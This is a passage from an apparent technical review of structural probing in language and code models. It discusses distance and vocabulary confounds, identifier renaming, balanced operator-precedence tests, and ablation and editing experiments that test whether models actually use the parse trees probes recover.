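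The generated sentences help separate the effects of depth and distance. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost clause is the deepest, but its subject and verb are adjacent. Accuracy was higher for the inner clauses than for the outer ones, so closeness mattered more than depth. A single phrase between subject and verb was enough to cause errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", a version of the probe that also predicts the direction and type of each edge produced more wrong parses than right ones, often linking the verb to the nearer noun. BERT-large made this error less often.

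The probes still recovered far more edges than a baseline that used text distance plus random noise, so the distance between words cannot explain the whole score. In Vigneaux and colleagues' regression for BERT-base, doubling the distance between the words of every edge in a relation lowered the predicted share of recovered edges by about 17 percentage points. The effect had the same direction in all five models they tested, which had peak UUAS scores between 76 and 82 per cent. The regression compares existing relations, which also differ in other ways, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the generated sentences.

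They also probed a RoBERTa model trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its UUAS was only 9.3 per cent, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base, and text distance no longer predicted which relations the probe recovered. This shows that the probe cannot build the trees from vocabulary alone. The result does not separate the effect of syntax from that of word distance, because shuffling destroys both. Linking neighbouring words recovers nearly half the edges, so the model trained on shuffled sentences evidently did not encode even which words were adjacent.

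Code weakens the link between text distance and tree distance but does not remove it. In `f(x, y, z)`, the two brackets share a parent despite the five tokens between them. The last token of one function and the first token of the next are adjacent in the text but far apart in the tree. A probe that relied only on closeness in the text would get both pairs wrong. But a model that matches brackets could get the first pair right without parsing what is inside them, so bracket matching partly replaces closeness as a shortcut. AST-Probe avoids the text-distance problem by comparing only neighbouring tokens. For probes that use all pairs, reporting scores separately for each text distance would show how much the result depends on it.

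### Predictable and varied words

A word's predictability affected the probe's accuracy much less than its position did. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured predictability by *surprisal*, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the language model gives the word after the preceding text. A highly predictable word therefore has a surprisal near 0. Surprisal had little effect on accuracy in either natural or generated sentences, so the probe is unlikely to succeed mainly on familiar phrases, though the result concerns English and edges between words.

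The variety of words in a relation does matter. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with *similarity-aware entropy*:

H = −Σₓ p(x) · log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) · p(y)

where p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have x as the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity between two words, from 0 to 1. For a relation with two equally common heads, H is 1 bit if the heads are unrelated but only 0.15 bits if their similarity is 0.8. In BERT-base, each additional bit lowered the predicted share of recovered edges by about 8 points, with text distance held constant. The variety of dependent words had no comparable effect. A probe that had found a fully abstract relation should not depend on which words fill it, so this result suggests that part of the score comes from vocabulary.

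For code, the effect probably depends on the kind of token. Keywords and operators make the vocabulary problem worse than in English, because each has a usual place in the tree. Identifiers are far more varied, and programmers choose them for their meaning. For example, `i` is often a loop counter, and `self` usually comes first in a method's parameter list. However, an experimenter can rename an identifier throughout a program without changing the tree, which gives much better control over vocabulary than English allows.

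### Renaming identifiers and removing formatting

Renaming in code resembles the nonsense-word tests in English. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that probe performance did not carry over to those tests. In code, the parser can confirm that renaming leaves the tree unchanged. Published renaming experiments are similar, but they measure things other than the performance of syntax probes.

In its renaming comparison, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* replaced the names of variables, parameters and fields with random strings of 2 to 7 characters, leaving keywords and library names alone. It kept only functions that still passed their unit tests. It did not report its syntax-tree classifier's accuracy on the renamed code. The average vector it compared also includes every keyword and bracket, which renaming leaves in place, so that vector can stay similar even if the distances between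 variables change.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, tested a probe directly on renamed code, although their targets were the roles of variables instead of syntax. A "gatherer", for example, accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value seen so far. They probed five models of 2 to 12 billion parameters and compared them with simple classifiers that saw only the variable's name or the preceding code. For 100 pairs of variables per role, they gave the variable a neutral name and measured how often each method ranked a variable with the role above one without it:

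| Method | Original name | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.602 | 0.492 |
| Text of the preceding code | 0.740 | 0.723 |
| Probe | 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than after renaming | 0.878 to 0.887 |

The name-only classifier fell to chance, as expected, while the probe's performance dropped very little, so the probe did not depend much on the variable's own name. But the other names and comments stayed in place, and the text classifier still did well.

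Vasson and colleagues also edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probe scored the original above the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of 1,698 pairs, but still classified 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables as having the role. Similarly, a probe that predicts tree distances may rank them correctly, placing `b` closer to `c` than to `a`, but get both distances wrong.

To check whether a structural probe's score depends on identifier names, an experimenter could train the probe on ordinary code and test it on the same functions before and after renaming. Swapping names that already occur in a function, such as `price` and `count`, would be better than inventing random strings, which the model may split into more tokens. A large drop in score would show a dependence on names, but that dependence could be in the model or in the probe. Retraining the probe on renamed code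 would help to distinguish the two. If the score recovers, the model still encodes the tree, but in a way that the first probe could not read.

No published experiment appears to remove indentation, or to scramble code, before fitting a structural probe. The closest result is Troshin and Chirkova's finding that masking punctuation removed most of the code models' advantage over BERT. Indentation is part of the grammar in Python, but Java's parser ignores it, so it can even be misleading:

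```
if (ready)
    start();
    log();
```

Without braces, the `if` controls only `start()`, and `log()` always runs. Correcting the indentation of `log()` would not change any tree distance. If the probe predicted a smaller distance between `log` and `start` in the misleadingly indented version, the model or the probe would be relying on layout.

Scrambling the tokens is harder to interpret because the result usually has no parse tree. Training a new model on scrambled code, as in the RoBERTa experiment, would show whether vocabulary alone can explain the results, but it would again remove token closeness and syntax together.

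### A balanced test of precedence

Another approach is to choose expressions in which the cheap cues cannot help. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment. It compares `a + b * c` with `a * b + c`. The variables have the same names and positions in both, neither has brackets, and the operators differ only in order. With tokens as leaves, the tree distances between the variables are:

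| Pair | `a + b * c` | `a * b + c` |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3 | 2 |
| b and c | 2 | 3 |
| a and c | 3 | 3 |

The probe must place `b` closer to its partner in the multiplication, which is `c` in the first expression and `a` in the second. A rule based only on position, a right-branching tree and a rule based on the variables' names each give the same answer for both expressions, so they get one of each pair right and score 50 per cent. Embeddings without context also score 50 per cent, because each variable has the same vector in both expressions. If a pair counts as solved only when both answers are right, all these methods score 0 and random guessing scores 25 per cent.

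An untrained network could do better than chance because its layers mix information about the operators into the variables' vectors, so it is the most important baseline here. A trained model that beats it has learned something about operators, but not necessarily a tree, because the rule that `*` binds more tightly than `+` is enough to solve every pair.

Adding `(a + b) * c` and `a * (b + c)` separates the table from a fuller analysis, because the brackets override precedence in both:

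| Rule | Correct without brackets | Correct with brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Always group b with c | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Precedence table only | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Brackets only, otherwise guess | 1 of 2 on average | 2 of 2 |
| Brackets first, then precedence | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The last rule is already a small parser. When a grammar is exact, some set of rules will always produce the right tree, so a test can exclude only the sets too simple to count as parsing.

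Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues came closest to this design. Their expressions combine `+` or `-` with `*` or `/`, in both orders, with and without brackets. But their probe predicted the order of evaluation, not distances between operands. Without brackets, the multiplication or division always comes first, so the operator's identity is enough to predict the order. They reported no lookup-table baseline. They also kept only expressions that the model answered correctly, which can remove one expression from a balanced pair.

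If every test expression has one `+` and one `*`, the second operator can be predicted from the first, so tests of models that read from left to right should also include expressions such as `a + b + c`. There, `a` and `b` are 2 edges apart, compared with 3 in `a + b * c`, but such a model gives each of them the same vector in both expressions, so no probe can get both distances right. A probe can still tell whether `b` is closer to `a` or `c`, because the vector for `c` depends on the whole expression.

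C has a harder case that no table of operators can resolve. The line `a * b;` multiplies two variables, unless an earlier line has defined `a` as a type, in which case it declares `b` as a pointer. In a typical syntax tree, `a` and `b` are 2 edges apart in the multiplication and 3 in the declaration. The tokens on the line are the same in both cases, and the definition that determines the tree can be hundreds of tokens earlier.

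## Testing whether the model uses the tree

Even after controls for brackets, token distance and vocabulary, a high probe score shows only that the tree can be read from the hidden representations. The model may not use the tree to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers change the part of the representation that encodes the tree and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

### Why a readable tree may go unused

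Suppose a token's vector has three numbers. The first two give the token's place in the syntax tree, and the third records which bracket is still open. If the next layer multiplies the first two numbers by zero, its output depends only on the third. A probe can still recover the tree perfectly from the first two, because the weights in its matrix B are learned separately from the next layer's weights.

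Training doesn't necessarily remove information the model doesn't use. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so whatever an early layer added stays readable until a later one cancels it.

If models used the tree that a structural probe reads, models with higher probe scores would probably be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It compared each model's probe score (UUAS) with its accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired English sentences in which the model should give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Probe scores explained about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. For some difficult pairs, the paper also checked whether the probe recovered the one edge that matters, such as the edge from subject to verb. The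 probe's success on that edge matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

These comparisons are indirect, since models could use the tree and still differ in accuracy for other reasons. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have settled whether models use the tree, because a control probe trained on word meanings correlated well with accuracy on irregular word forms, which are unrelated to meaning.

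### Removing a subspace and comparing the damage

Intervening on a single model is more direct. In an ablation, the experimenter takes the directions that a probe uses and builds the matrix P that projects a vector onto them. At one layer, every vector h becomes

h′ = h − P·h

and the remaining layers run as usual. If accuracy falls, the later layers needed something in that subspace. It may not have been the tree, because the same directions can also carry position or word identity. Experimenters therefore remove other things for comparison:

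| What the experimenter removes | What the comparison helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal size | damage from any removal of that size |
| Leading principal components | damage from removing the directions in which vectors vary most |
| Subspace for an unrelated property | damage from removing any readable information |

The random subspace is a weak baseline because, in a space of 5,000 dimensions, six random directions hold on average only 0.12 per cent of a vector's squared length, while six leading principal components can hold most of the variation.

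Setting the component to zero can also produce vectors unlike any the later layers received in training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists less disruptive replacements, such as the component's average value over other inputs or its value on one other input. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the reverse test, which keeps only the subspace to check whether it is sufficient as well as necessary.

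The size of the damage can mislead even with good comparisons. *SMolLM* (2026) studies a small model that writes chemical formulas by running the same block eight times. Removing one attention head from the first pass cut the share of valid formulas by 23 points, but removing the whole first pass cut it by only 0.5 points. Some of the damage from removing the head must therefore have come from how the rest of the network handled the faulty result. The damage can also understate how much the model uses the tree, since removing a subspace may do no harm if the model holds a second copy of the tree elsewhere.

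### Removing the tree from a path-finding task

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues applied this method to trees described in a prompt. Each prompt gives a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asks for the shortest path between two nodes, or through three nodes in order. Of the 1,000 prompts, 917 use trees of depth 2, which have seven nodes, and the rest use trees of depth 1. Three reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, found the exact path for 22.7, 70.5 and 88.5 per cent of prompts, in order of model size. The best of three chat models did so for 17.9 per cent.

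The researchers reduced the hidden representations of the node numbers in the final answer to their first 10 principal components, which held about 90 per cent of the variance in most layers. On these components, they trained one probe to fit the unsquared distance ‖B·xᵢ − B·xⱼ‖ to the tree distance, and a linear regression to predict each node's depth. Unsquared distances cannot fit a seven-node tree exactly, but the distance probe did fairly well on the largest reasoning model, with a mean squared error of 0.40, which means a typical error of roughly 0.6 edges. The error was lower on paths that the model got right. It was also lower in larger reasoning models, whereas larger code models had scored lower on tree distance.

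Dawes and colleagues then tested the same probes on trees of depth 3 and 4, many with missing branches. Predicted distances still correlated strongly with the true ones in the middle and later layers, although the absolute errors grew. Predicted depths correlated with the true ones at only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that distance depends on the relation between two nodes, while depth needs a stable reference to the root.

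A node's position in the answer offers a simpler explanation (this is original analysis). On a shortest path, the tree distance between two nodes equals the number of steps between them in the written answer. In the path `5 0 3 6`, node 5 is three edges from node 6 and also three places before it. Half the prompts ask for a single path, and on those a probe that detects only position would get every distance right, however deep the tree. Position doesn't give a node's depth in this way, so depth should transfer less well. Paths that turn back would distinguish the two explanations. In `5 0 3 0 2`, for example, nodes 5 and 2 are four places apart but only two edges apart. Dawes and colleagues show examples in which repeated visits to a node have similar vectors, but they picked these examples for their quality.

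The ablation removed the distance probe's five dimensions together with the depth probe's one at layer 31 of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. It used only prompts that the model had originally answered correctly. Removing these six dimensions lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six leading principal components of the model's reasoning text. Removing the leading components of the node numbers lowered it somewhat more.

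Directions chosen without any knowledge of the tree therefore did as much harm as the tree subspace, so the loss is hard to attribute to hierarchy. The probe's subspace also had to lie within the ten leading components of the node vectors, so removing it necessarily removed a lot of variation. Six random directions from within those ten components would be a fairer comparison. When the researchers kept 50 components instead of 10, the probe predicted distances better, but removing its subspace changed the model's output scores much less. They attribute this to noise in the larger space, but it may also be that most of the original damage came from losing high-variance directions. Removing the tree subspace did shift the output scores more than removing the components of the reasoning text did, which is some evidence for a more specific effect.

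The researchers repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 400 written solutions from each of two models. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step depended on, so the target was an inferred graph, not an exact tree. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on problems that each model had originally solved:

| Subspace removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
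|---|---|---|
| Random, equal size | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The reasoning model had solved about 364 problems, so a drop of 5.49 points compared with 2.75 means it lost 20 answers compared with 10. Removing depth and distance together cost fewer answers than removing distance alone, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise. The chat model lost about 103 answers compared with 19, a difference much harder to dismiss as noise. Dawes and colleagues attribute the chat model's loss to a more fragile computation, not to a better representation of hierarchy.

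Testing only questions the model originally answered correctly also means that accuracy can only fall. The researchers avoided this on HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical reasoning, by including questions the model had initially got wrong. On the common-ancestor questions, removing the distance subspace changed which ones the reasoning model got right, but not how many. It initially got 33 of 82 right. After the removal, it kept 17 of those and got 16 others right. With a random subspace removed, it kept 24 and gained 11, for a total of 35.

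### Trees stated in a prompt and trees implied by syntax

Even a clear effect on path-finding would be weak evidence about parsing. The path-finding prompt contains the tree's edges and a question about them, so a model can hardly answer reliably without using the tree in some form. In code, the model must derive the tree from the tokens, and it can often predict well by tracking something simpler, such as which bracket is open.

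The tokens also differ, because each number in a path names a node, whereas most AST nodes have no token of their own. *H-Probes* is therefore evidence about whether a model can use a tree-like arrangement of vectors at all. Separate tests are needed to determine whether reading code produces such an arrangement and whether the model then uses it.

### Interventions on models of brackets, arithmetic and code

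Sharma and colleagues deleted the depth and distance subspaces from their two-layer bracket transformers, and accuracy on distant bracket pairs barely changed. At low ranks, removing the distance subspace did less damage than removing a random subspace of the same size. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. The task requires finding one earlier token, which attention can do without a full set of tree distances.

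The tree may still have helped direct that attention. Sharma and colleagues report that the depth and distance directions help determine where the second layer attends. If so, removing them after that step would be too late to have an effect.

In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Nishit Singh studied models trained on strings of crossing brackets. Removing a single direction, taken from a depth probe, cut the share of strings predicted entirely correctly to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Counting only fully correct strings magnifies small errors, since a model with 95 per cent accuracy per position would get only about 8 per cent of 50-symbol strings fully correct if errors were independent.

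Much of the contrast probably comes from what the two languages require. When bracket types may cross, a closing bracket is valid whenever the count for its type is above zero, so depth is almost enough to determine which closing brackets are valid. Singh also removed the direction just before the output layer. The result shows that this layer uses the count, but it doesn't show that earlier steps compute with it.

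Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) report a negative result for arithmetic in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained transformers on expressions in which each operator comes before its operands, so a model must track how many operands are still missing. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few active features, and found one feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. Setting this feature to a high, zero or negative value changed nothing in the examples they report; where four expressions were missing, the model still wrote four. The model could still be counting, since other features may have carried the same count.

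Research on larger models has mostly examined components instead of syntactic subspaces. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) removed attention heads and other blocks to find 26 components that complete brackets. A probe could recover nesting depth from the untrained model (R² of 0.864), but it could recover the distance back to the latest open bracket only after training (R² rose from 0.034 to 0.684).

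Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, traced how CodeLlama-7B closes lines such as `print(str(1`. Two attention heads focus on the innermost open call, but one supports the correct number of closing brackets while the other always supports two. The researchers measured these contributions without removing a subspace. *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?* (2024) does intervene, but it changes the input, masking chosen types of syntax-tree node.

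Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado left the link between syntactic knowledge and performance on code tasks to future work. No one appears to have published the results of removing or editing a syntactic subspace in a code model and measuring the effect on its output.

### Turning one parse into another

An edit can be more informative than a removal because researchers can predict which new output it should produce. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", which have a different tree for each reading. The missing word is "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

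The researchers kept a distance probe fixed and adjusted BERT's vectors in small steps until the predicted distances came close to those of the chosen tree. They then ran the remaining layers on the edited vectors. Across many middle layers, edits towards the plural tree raised the probability of plural verbs more than edits towards the singular tree did. This is a good comparison because both edits use the same sentence and probe.

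Non-linear distance probes worked better than the linear one, and edits based on depth had no consistent effect. No edits to a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions had a consistent effect either, even though the probe recovered the intended trees from the model's edited vectors, so this model seems to have had a tree that the probe could read but the model did not use.

In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) made similar edits to GPT-2, which reads from left to right. After "Even though the band left the party", "the party" may be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". Editing towards the second reading made matching continuations about eight times as likely at the best layer, though the researchers describe their effects as small in absolute terms. Of their three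 probes, only a small neural network that predicts a parser's next action worked. Edits through a probe built on Hewitt and Manning's distances failed, even though the distances it predicted had correlated at 0.85 with the true ones in the largest GPT-2. GPT-2 apparently uses some information about the parse, but perhaps not in the form of squared distances.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues made the nearest attempt at such a test for operator precedence. For `3 + 4 * 5`, they swapped individual components between the vectors of `+` and `*`, aiming to change the answer from 23 to 35, the result of adding first. They ranked the components by how much each swap raised the score of 35, then swapped the best ones together. This worked in "multiple instances", but they give no success rate and no comparison with random swaps. Because they chose components that raised the score of 35, the swaps could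 have promoted that answer directly, without changing how the model groups the expression.

### A decisive experiment on operator precedence

A better experiment would choose the edit from the tree alone and only then look at the answer. The expression `9 - 2 * 3 - 1` is useful because its five possible groupings all have different values:

| Grouping | Value |
|---|---|
| `(9 - (2 * 3)) - 1`, the correct one | 2 |
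| `9 - ((2 * 3) - 1)` | 4 |
| `9 - (2 * (3 - 1))` | 5 |
| `(9 - 2) * (3 - 1)` | 14 |
| `((9 - 2) * 3) - 1` | 20 |

The model should read the whole expression in both directions and predict a masked answer, so that every token's vector can reflect the full tree. It must also calculate all five bracketed versions correctly, or it might be unable to give the new answer regardless of the edit. The experimenter would fit a linear distance probe on other expressions and check that the probe passes the balanced precedence pair. They would then edit the vectors as little as possible, and only within the probe's subspace, until the probe's distances match one of the four wrong groupings.

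For comparison, the experimenter would make edits of the same size, some random within the leading principal components and others in a subspace that encodes the digits. Each layer needs its own test, because an edit made after the model has multiplied 2 by 3 may come too late. The experimenter should choose the layer on one set of expressions and report results on another.

If the model uses the tree distances, edits towards the four wrong groupings should produce 4, 5, 14 and 20 respectively, far more often than the comparison edits do. Editing a bracketed expression towards the normal grouping should likewise change its answer to 2. Several results would count against this:

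- **The answer stays at 2 at every layer.** This is strong evidence against use if the probe still reads the new tree in later layers. If the old tree reappears there, the model probably had a second copy.
- **Random edits produce the predicted values just as often.** The effect is then not specific to the tree.
- **The edit towards 4 leaves the answer at 2, while the edits towards 14 and 20 work.** Both 2 and 4 come from multiplying 2 by 3 first, so the model may use a simple signal for which operation comes first without using the rest of the tree.

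If the answers matched none of the five groupings, that would suggest the edit had only damaged the calculation. If edits made with the linear probe failed but edits made with a non-linear probe produced all four values, the model would be using the tree in a form other than squared distances.
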